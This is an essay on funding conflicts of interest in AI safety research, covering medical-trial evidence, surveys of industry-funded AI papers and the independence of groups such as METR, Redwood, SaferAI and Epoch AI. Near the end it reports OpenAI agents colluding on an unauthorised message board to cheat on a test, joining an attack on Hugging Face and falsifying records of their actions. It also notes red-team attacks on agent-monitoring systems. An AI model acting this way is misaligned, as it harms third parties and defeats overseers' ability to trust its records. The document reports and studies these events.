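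Other experiments have had different results. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in a later review, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, that disclosure works best in laboratory games that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or scientist with a conflict usually believes the advice, and the listener may believe it too. Cain led the original experiments, so he isn't a neutral judge of their critics, but the distinction between deliberate lies and sincere advice is sensible.

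Competition might keep advisers honest without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, also used coin jars but gave the advisers reputations to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Whether competition helps depends on what the clients want. Gujarat's auditors competed fiercely, but the plants that hired them wanted cheap, favourable reports, so competition made the audits worse. An AI company choosing an evaluator may want a rigorous test, or only a certificate to show its customers.

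AI papers and evaluation reports can easily name their funders, but a second, independent result is harder to provide. If only one outside group has had proper access to a model, readers who learn that the developer paid for the test have nothing to compare its result with.

### How doctors read a funding statement

Disclosure can also make readers too suspicious of good research. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. They randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder.

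The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when trials had the same methods, the odds of the doctors being more willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one (odds ratio 0.52). If half of them reached a given level of willingness after a government-funded trial, about a third would reach it after a company-funded one. They also discounted large, well-run company trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried Kesselheim's team, which argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, "not its funding disclosure".

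The doctors' distrust may have been reasonable. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* notes that a summary can't reveal withheld data, ghostwriting or an unpublished second trial. If these are more common in company research, it is rational to trust a company trial a little less even when its methods look the same. Oostrom's finding that much of the sponsorship effect probably comes from unpublished trials supports this. But the finding doesn't show how much less to trust any particular trial, and company funding is less reason to doubt a large trial registered in advance than a small unregistered one.

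The experiment may also exaggerate how much doctors react in practice. The doctors knew that the trials weren't real and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), so the researchers' aim was fairly clear. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues avoided this in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) by not telling 354 French family doctors the purpose of the study. Each doctor read one of 75 summaries of real company-funded trials with favourable results and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10.

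Naming the funder raised the average confidence rating by 0.2 points. Naming both the funder and the authors' financial ties lowered it by 0.4. Either difference could be due to chance. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and it can't rule out a fall of about a point. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, an experiment with Dutch psychiatrists and a fictitious drug, also found that disclosing industry funding didn't change how reliable they thought a trial was. Psychiatrists with more research experience were more sceptical of the trial, and those who saw drug company representatives were less sceptical.

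A funding statement can therefore lead some readers to dismiss a sound study, while others ignore the statement. The same could happen with AI safety papers. Readers of drug research can at least check estimates of how much sponsorship matters and a public list of trials. An AI evaluation would be easier to judge if its report also stated whether the company could block publication and how many other tests the evaluator had run.

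### Registering studies in advance

In 2000, the US government opened an online registry of clinical trials, where researchers can tell the public what they plan to measure before they know the results. The law later required many trials to register.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. All the later teams had publicly registered their main outcome in advance, while none of the earlier teams had.

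In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented about half of the later trials as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

This was not an experiment, and among other changes around 2000, heart patients were getting better treatment, which left a new drug less room to improve on it. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to attribute confidently to registration alone, but the 12 trials show how the freedom researchers had before registration could have produced many of the earlier successes. Having a company as co-sponsor made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Publicly funded researchers evidently still hope their treatment works, and charity-funded AI safety researchers likewise hope to find a method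 that works or a striking example of dangerous behaviour.

An AI evaluator could register the model version and the choices that can bias the result of a test, such as the score that would count as dangerous. If publishing the plan would help someone misuse the model or let the company train for the test, the evaluator could file a sealed copy and release it later. A registry would also reveal tests that nobody reported.

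No one can require AI safety researchers across the field to register their experiments in advance. Medical journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but AI companies publish safety results on their own websites, often on the day they release a model. Large funders could start without waiting for a law. For example, Coefficient Giving could require registration for suitable experiments it funds, which would cover much of the charity-funded work but none of the companies' own. Exploratory research would need an exemption, because researchers looking for unknown kinds of failure can't list them all beforehand.

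### The Health Effects Institute

Government and industry can also pay for research together. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set it up and agreed to split its core costs about equally. It grew out of a 1977 law that required vehicle makers to ensure that new emission controls didn't create unreasonable health risks. The makers therefore needed research that the regulator would believe.

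Neither side chooses the studies. The institute has an independent board, a committee that selects research, and a separate committee that reviews the results. It publishes findings whether or not they suit its sponsors. A vehicle maker can't easily stop one unwelcome study, although the sponsors could still threaten to withdraw from the whole arrangement.

The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s. A Harvard study of six American cities had found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The government relied on this and a second study to set strict new limits on fine particles, and critics in industry demanded the raw data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which chose an outside team to reanalyse it. The team's report in 2000, which vehicle makers had helped to pay for, strengthened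 the case for regulating pollution by finding a difference of 28% and broadly confirming the second study.

This famous case shows that industry money can pay for an unwelcome answer when the sponsors can't choose the researchers or block the report. But the circumstances suited joint funding, because the data already existed and both sides wanted to know whether the original analysis was right. A single case also can't show how the institute's research compares with what other funders would have produced, and nobody assigned studies to the institute at random.

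An AI institute on this model could take half its money from a levy on developers and half from government. Philanthropists would be a poor substitute for government, because many of them hold AI shares. A government that badly wants AI growth would also be a weaker counterweight than an environmental regulator. AI companies would need a reason to accept results they dislike, such as a law requiring credible outside evidence before they release a powerful model.

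Access to models would be the hardest condition for an independent institute to meet. Scientists can measure a city's air without a car company's permission, but outside researchers can study an AI model only on the developer's terms unless the developer releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The institute would need a legal right to test models whose weights haven't been released. Otherwise, a company that couldn't choose the researchers could still limit what they see.

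## What surveys of AI papers show about industry money

The evidence that sponsors tend to get more favorable results comes from medicine, tobacco, food and energy. In AI, researchers have instead mostly measured how many academics have taken company money, how many papers have company authors or funders, and how often other researchers cite those papers.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) started much of the debate by comparing large technology firms with cigarette makers. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, a Philip Morris scheme to find European scientists who might speak against limits on second-hand smoke. According to the paper, both industries gave universities more money once the public had turned against them, cigarette makers in 1954 and technology firms in the late 2010s, after foreign agents had used Facebook to influence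 the 2016 US election.

To measure how common industry funding was, the researchers searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies. A wider count included company funding during graduate study and any past job, internship or consulting. Many professors gave too little information to classify, so the table also shows the lowest and highest possible figures, which assume that none or all of these professors had industry ties.

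| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Possible range | Any financial tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 52% | 29–73% | 84% | 47–91% |
| 135 who work on AI | 58% | 36–74% | 88% | 56–93% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 58% | 39–71% | 97% | 65–98% |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. It is probably too high for the whole group, because a single award on a website was enough to count as a tie, while ruling out ties required a full CV. The figures also cover whole careers, so an internship 15 years ago counts as much as a current grant. Companies had directly funded the same share of ethics researchers as of AI researchers generally, so there is no sign here that they singled out potential critics.

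The same study found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in Nature and Science had at least one author with a past or present tie. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for a large technology firm, and the remaining workshop featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

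Some academics dismissed the paper as "conspiratorial", according to New Statesman (2021). Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the parallel with tobacco is imperfect. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and showing that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy is much harder than showing that smoking has killed someone. No lawsuit has opened technology firms' files the way the Minnesota case opened those of cigarette makers, so the paper doesn't claim to prove intent. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly to provoke, because early readers had trusted peer review to deal with any bias.

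Technology firms also differ from cigarette companies in that they use the research they pay for and hire the people who do it. A cigarette company had little use for a geneticist except to gain respectability, but a company that pays for an AI student's doctorate may simply be recruiting. The same grant can serve both purposes, so researchers can't separate them by counting grants.

Still, some later evidence supports the comparison. In October 2020, after the first version of the paper appeared online, a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" to resist European Commission proposals, according to the New Statesman. Google has also treated funding as a reason for doubt when it suited the company, questioning a campaign group's research on Google-funded academics because the group was funded by Oracle, which was in dispute with Google.

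### Company authors and company funders

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest survey and covers language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded nearly 67,000 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and could use 58,687 of them. A program sorted the authors' stated employers by searching for words such as "University" or "GmbH" and for company names such as Meta.

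At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops. Only company authors wrote 2.7% of the papers, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities.

Bosten and Kleinberg can't say what share of conflicts authors disclosed, because the ACL doesn't require a conflict of interest statement. They counted only ties visible on a paper's first page, so a professor who consults for Google or owns Nvidia shares but lists only a university counts as purely academic. They suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox to paper submissions.

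*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked instead for funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% named a company, 51% named only other funders, such as governments, and 40% named no funder. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies had started skipping conferences and publishing on their own websites, so the decline may not mean that companies had less influence.

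The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The gap is large, but companies may fund teams that are already well known, and they pay for widely used and cited tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Funding explains under 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation.

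They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% of the other groups. These percentages are misleading because each group had a different threshold for high impact. The percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to qualify, a paper with other funding 893, and an unfunded paper 380. Larger groups usually have higher thresholds, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

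Another measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, allows for the size of each group:

ratio = citations a group receives ÷ citations expected from its share of papers

If company-funded work makes up 10% of papers and gets 15% of citations, the ratio of its citation share to its paper share is 1.5. By 2021, this ratio was above 1 for citations in papers at the leading conferences.

The paper's full title also claims "greater insularity" for company-funded research, but its own numbers contradict this. Insularity here means how much more often company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers than the three groups do on average. The difference was 2 percentage points, and both other groups favoured their own group's papers more strongly. Company-funded papers did cite more recent work, but only by about three months. The work they cited was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03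 years for unfunded papers. This whole difference might arise because companies put much of their money into fast-moving subjects such as language processing.

### Hidden ties in social media research

The best evidence on undisclosed ties comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in Nature, Science, PNAS and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a tie if, within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules, one of these companies had funded or employed an author, or its staff had worked with an author.

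Industry ties were found for 49% of the papers, but readers could have spotted a tie in only 20%. Among papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did 30% of the peer reviewers who had agreed to be named.

The 49% figure depends on a broad definition. The most common tie was past collaboration, so a joint paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the company paid nothing. This is the main reason the figure is so much higher than the 10% that Gnewuch and Ruas found by reading acknowledgements. But the survey also misses many financial ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Share ownership, consulting and unrestricted gifts mostly didn't appear in those records.

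Company support was also very concentrated. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any company ties, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. Editors may therefore struggle to find reviewers who are both experienced and independent. AI safety is a small field with few funders, so it could easily have the same problem.

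Disclosure is also weak outside social media research. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026), a review of language-processing research for education, found 20 papers that acknowledged companies but few that discussed the possible conflict of interest.

### The questions companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of AI safety research. It compares five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. An AI model classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

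By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't avoiding the subject. But they concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while universities did most of the work on bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people are using a product. Universities published 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but the ratio was about six to one on medical uses and nearly seven to one on misinformation. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, so companies evidently do study faults that would put off paying customers.

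Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, which only 4% of company papers addressed. But only 6% of university papers addressed them, so the neglect is nearly as bad where companies don't set the agenda. The topic counts are also small and depend on the search terms. They are better evidence that companies and universities have different priorities than that companies avoid awkward questions.

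The social media survey found a similar pattern. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies might prefer studies that blame users, or they might know more people who already do such studies.

### Control of data and models

In a 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology firms' funding and control over data give them unusual power over what outsiders can find out. For example, anyone who wants to know what Instagram shows teenagers needs Meta's records.

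Their best example is a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta chose two academics with existing ties to the company to lead the outside team, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. An independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The researchers registered their plans in advance, but it later emerged that Meta had reduced harmful content during the study through 63 temporary measures. The published results therefore described platforms with less harmful content than usual, and the journals' reviewers didn't know this.

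Another project, Social Science One, gave academics access to Facebook data after a wait of almost two years. Researchers had already written several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Nobody has shown that Meta omitted these users on purpose, but the academics had no independent way to check the data.

Some of the other examples are weaker. Meta's researchers once used a lenient statistical test when measuring benefits to well-being, while the election study used a strict one. In that study, leaving the platform appeared to cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was significant before a correction for testing many outcomes (P = 0.015) but not afterwards (P = 0.076). Such corrections are normal, so this example is poor evidence of bias, though it shows how much the choice of test can matter.

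AI companies have even more control in some respects. Strauss and colleagues write that outsiders usually can't see users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, or internal test results. A developer could also strengthen a model's safeguards halfway through an outside test, much as Meta changed its platform, and the testers might never know. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics privacy-protected samples, accredited auditors more access, and regulators the power to demand the rest.

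Surveys of funding don't measure the influence developers have through control of access to their models. A university team with no company money would count as independent even if a developer had chosen which model it could test, for how long and with which records.

### Unlisted company roles in a policy paper

Disclosure matters most when researchers tell governments what to do. In September 2024, during a dispute over an AI safety bill in California, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that evidence of AI risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". Its 17 authors listed only universities and research institutes as their employers.

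*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that five of them also had company roles. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. Calls to wait for more evidence can delay rules that would cost such companies money, and cigarette and oil companies made similar calls for decades.

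The original group had added a note in October 2024 saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave their personal views. The note didn't name the companies. A longer version of the article, published in a journal in July 2025, named company roles for three of the five and for several authors whom Casper and colleagues hadn't counted.

The omission is a clear failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show that company interests shaped the argument. The 2024 article also asked for more openness from AI developers and better monitoring of harm, which companies may not welcome. Most of its authors weren't among the five, and many people without company ties also want strong evidence before governments regulate.

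RAND, an American research institute, has since set a better example. It gave the peer reviewers of *AI Security Priorities* (2026) the authors' full conflict of interest statement and asked them to check whether the paper's methods or recommendations favoured the authors.

### Designing the missing study

Nobody appears to have tested whether the conclusions of AI safety papers differ by funder. Strauss and colleagues compared topics and citations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that others use their data to compare how company and university authors present findings, or to follow researchers before and after they join a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also leave bias in findings to future work.

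A first study could start with the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, bring the list up to date and keep those that test a specific model or safeguard. It should add the safety reports that companies publish with new models, which Strauss and colleagues left out. It would then sort the papers into four groups:

- an author works for the company whose model or method the paper tests
- that company paid for the work or gave the researchers free computing power
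- the money came from a donor or foundation with AI shares at the time
- the researchers had no such tie

The third group matters most for equity-tied funding, and no existing survey covers it. A researcher would find the funder's name in a paper's acknowledgements, but would also have to find out what shares the funder held when it made the grant.

The main outcome would be whether a paper concludes that the model is safe enough or that the safeguard works. "Favourable to industry" would be too vague a measure, because a company may like a finding that its model is dangerously capable if this makes the product look powerful. Some philanthropists who worry about AI might also prefer alarming results. The researchers should record the level of danger, the success of the safeguard and any policy advice separately, and register beforehand which result they expect from each group.

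As in Lesser and colleagues' study of drinks, two people would code each paper's conclusions without seeing who wrote or funded it. Their copies should also leave out the names of the models. The coders should guess each paper's funder, since correct guesses would show that the blinding had failed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) has ready-made instructions for sorting papers by authors' employers and for supporting each judgement with a quotation. An AI model could do a first pass, but preferably not one made by a company whose products the papers test.

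The number of papers depends on the size of the gap. A standard approximation, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

papers per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of favourable conclusions in the two groups being compared.

| Favourable without a tie | Favourable with a tie | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
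| 52% | 78% | 49 |
| 50% | 64% | 193 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

The first row uses the gap that Ahn and colleagues found for drug researchers with financial ties, and the second uses roughly the Cochrane estimate for sponsored drug trials. About 300 papers per group would be a sensible target, because several papers from one team aren't fully independent evidence. The existing sample has 383 company papers and 795 university papers. If the coders could classify the conclusions of only a third of them, the sample would be large enough to detect a gap of about 15 percentage points, but probably not a smaller one.

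Even a clear gap could arise innocently if companies test safer models or easier problems. The best way to check would be to use Oostrom's method from drug research and compare tests of the same model by its developer, a rival and an outside group. The tests would need to cover the same version and the same danger, so there may be only a few dozen usable comparisons at first.

Such a study would still miss results that companies never published, which may account for much of the sponsorship effect in drug research.

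## The dispute over the independence of AI safety groups

Nobody has yet compared AI safety findings by funder, so people who argue about the field's independence rely mostly on individual cases. They make two nearly opposite accusations.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a small campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave her nonsensical reasons for refusing to explore a pause. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy's staff did this "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

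Critics on the American right complain that AI wealth funds too much alarm. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, portrays the panic over AI as a political ploy by the industry's biggest players. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off new demands for reform. Crozier (2026) makes the accusation about funding directly in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Critics suspect that the aim is favourable regulation. Some think the safety campaign is designed to sideline American companies that prefer open-source models, which anyone can download and run, according to Hallas's *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (2026).

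Neither accuser is disinterested. Elmore's post includes an appeal for donations, and Sacks made his career investing in technology companies.

### What each side should expect to find

Elmore and Sacks would both expect groups with Anthropic-linked money to treat Anthropic gently, but they would expect different things from the rest of those groups' work.

| Subject | If Elmore is right | If Sacks is right |
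|---|---|---|
| The danger from AI | Funded groups call it manageable while companies keep building | Funded groups exaggerate it |
| New rules | Funded groups propose ones too weak to slow Anthropic | Funded groups propose strict ones that hurt Anthropic's rivals more |
| OpenAI and Meta | They get the same gentle treatment as Anthropic | They get harsher treatment than Anthropic |
| Campaigns for a halt | Anthropic-linked funders refuse to pay | The same, since a halt would hurt Anthropic too |

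Both accusers also have to rule out the possibility that funders simply acted on their beliefs. Someone who in 2021 thought AI was dangerous, and that a careful company was better than a careless one, might have invested in Anthropic, paid for warnings about AI and doubted that a halt could work. That person's grants would look much the same whether or not the shares influenced them. The informative cases are those where beliefs and financial interests would lead to different grants, such as when a funder's grants change after it sells its shares.

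Both accusations are weakened by the fact that at least one funder with a link to Anthropic has given money to a group that wants a halt to AI development, including Anthropic's. Elmore told readers of her post that PauseAI US gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor.

Elmore's narrower claim about Open Philanthropy rests on her own account of what its staff told her. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an earlier appeal for votes in an online donation contest, she blamed "political reasons" instead. A refusal could come from loyalty to Anthropic, fear for the funder's reputation or a judgement that the group fell just short of the bar. One reader replied that people simply disagree about how well a pause movement would work and how much safety research they can do inside AI companies. Elmore answered that most objections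 to a pause come from wanting to stay on good terms with the industry. She may be right about some people, but if every reason for a refusal counts as a sign of capture, no funder could disprove the charge.

PauseAI US expected to spend $440,000 in a year with a staff of three. According to Stan, Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about 80 times that budget. Protests cost much less than AI research, so the gap doesn't prove prejudice, but it does mean one modest grant could transform a campaign group.

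Sacks's side can also point to actual donations. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action to promote AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the first $20 million, which many people expected to pay for political advertisements, came with a ban on influencing federal elections. People at Anthropic can still spend their own money on politics. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a political fund that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), and by March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns for four candidates.

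It is less clear whether the rules would favour Anthropic. Anthropic wants governments to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and ultimately be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, all of which would bind Anthropic itself. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Those measures would mostly hurt Chinese competitors, several of which publish their models. Rules about releasing a model are also harder on open-source developers, even if nobody intended that, because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

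A new Illinois law does not fit Sacks's theory well. From January 2028, it requires developers of the most advanced models to commission outside audits, but only if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A rule meant to protect Anthropic from small rivals would be unlikely to exempt those rivals.

### METR's refusal of company money

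METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its independence matters because it reviews safety claims by Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading ones. Its rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's Barnes wrote that it would take gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was telling Transformer that it was much stricter in practice. It seems to have tightened the rule as Anthropic's staff were getting richer, whereas a group seeking their money would have loosened it. Despite refusing these donations, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

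METR still has links to AI wealth. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Eric Schmidt and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021. AI companies also give it a lot of free access to their models, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's website names its main donors but not how much each gave, so readers can't tell how much of the money came from people with AI shares.

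In 2026 METR published at least six assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or security. For one of them, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results. Two exercises are very little evidence, but METR evidently wasn't lenient with Anthropic.

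However, a company may welcome a list of weaknesses to fix. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence. METR also relies on companies for access to their models, even if it refuses their money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a newsletter article about the field's finances, points out that companies voluntarily let METR test unreleased models and could shut it out after a critical report.

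### Redwood's investigation of OpenAI

Redwood depends on one funder far more than METR seems to. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found in Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so the fall may not mean that anyone withdrew support. But a group with such uneven income would struggle to replace its main donor.

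In August 2026, two METR employees and a Redwood contractor published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked for the investigation but didn't pay for it. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a Redwood post with the same title that Redwood's standard policy is to take no payment for such work.

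Redwood is therefore financially tied to Anthropic, not OpenAI, through the Anthropic stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit. If this tie slanted the report, the report would probably be too hard on OpenAI. Moskovitz had also donated to OpenAI early on and then fallen out with its leaders, according to the newspaper article that Jacobine reproduces.

The investigators reported damaging facts. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some developed ways to falsify records of their own actions. But the investigators also concluded that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, a finding that a report written to hurt OpenAI would probably have played down.

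OpenAI's control over the investigation's scope is a better reason for concern. OpenAI chose the period studied, 7–13 July, and supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators used. Their agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and how well the company responded. OpenAI covered some of this in its own report. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI admitted it didn't know about the attack for a week, but didn't disclose the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

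Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's post, also appears on METR's list of technical staff, so a company that consults both outside groups is not getting two fully separate opinions.

### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that grades twelve AI companies on how they manage risk, and Anthropic consistently comes first. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the rating method, and it publishes no conflict of interest policy.

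These ties look the most worrying of the four groups'. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic may rank first because it deserves to, or because the method rewards what it already does, such as publishing detailed safety policies. The falling score doesn't settle this, since a rater could criticise Anthropic sincerely and still have chosen criteria that suit it. It would be a better check if people with no ties to any AI company chose their own criteria and graded the same twelve companies.

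These details need to be confirmed from SaferAI's own records, because *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes careless mistakes elsewhere. It counts three downgrades but gives scores for only two, and it describes a $37.8 billion pledge as roughly seven times $336 million, when the pledge is more than a hundred times that amount.

### Epoch AI and OpenAI's mathematics questions

Epoch AI takes money from AI companies for particular projects. Its best-known conflict of interest concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions except 50 that Epoch AI held back.

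OpenAI was therefore paying for a test on which its own models would compete, and it had most of the answers. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, so Epoch couldn't tell even the mathematicians who contributed questions. Epoch later admitted that it should have negotiated harder.

The 50 hidden questions could expose blatant cheating, but not a small advantage. If OpenAI had trained a model on the other 250, the model should do noticeably worse on the hidden ones. But with only 50 hidden questions, chance can also produce a sizable gap. If a model trained on neither set can answer half of all such questions, its scores on the two sets will often differ by several percentage points, and in about one case in 20 they will differ by more than 15.

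Epoch AI is now unusually open about its funding. Its *Funders* page lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though not the fees, and commits Epoch to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also lists the amount each large donor gave. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million since 2022, or roughly 96% of the value of listed donations with a stated amount. On these figures, Epoch depends far more on one philanthropist's money than on gifts from anyone else, and this tie is larger than its tie to OpenAI.

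Epoch, which measures the AI industry's progress, also invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies, because gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". This strategy is known as mission hedging. An Epoch report of rapid progress could in principle raise the value of the shares it owns, although the effect is surely tiny for a diversified portfolio.

### Karnofsky and the donors' reasons

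Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led work on a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The new version, published in February 2026, recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out the difficulty that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

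Karnofsky deserves credit for publicly acknowledging this conflict of interest, but doing so doesn't remove it. A nonprofit could own no Anthropic shares and still get half its budget from people whose wealth depends on those shares. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had affected Coefficient's grants. But his former colleagues there could favour Anthropic without pressure from him, because they probably agree with him about many things.

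He also defends measures that help companies reduce risks without slowing them down, arguing that companies in a race are more likely to adopt precautions that take less money and time. That position suits the financial interests of an Anthropic shareholder.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role in funding AI safeguards because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". This explanation conflicts with the idea that Coefficient serves Anthropic, although Smith also describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

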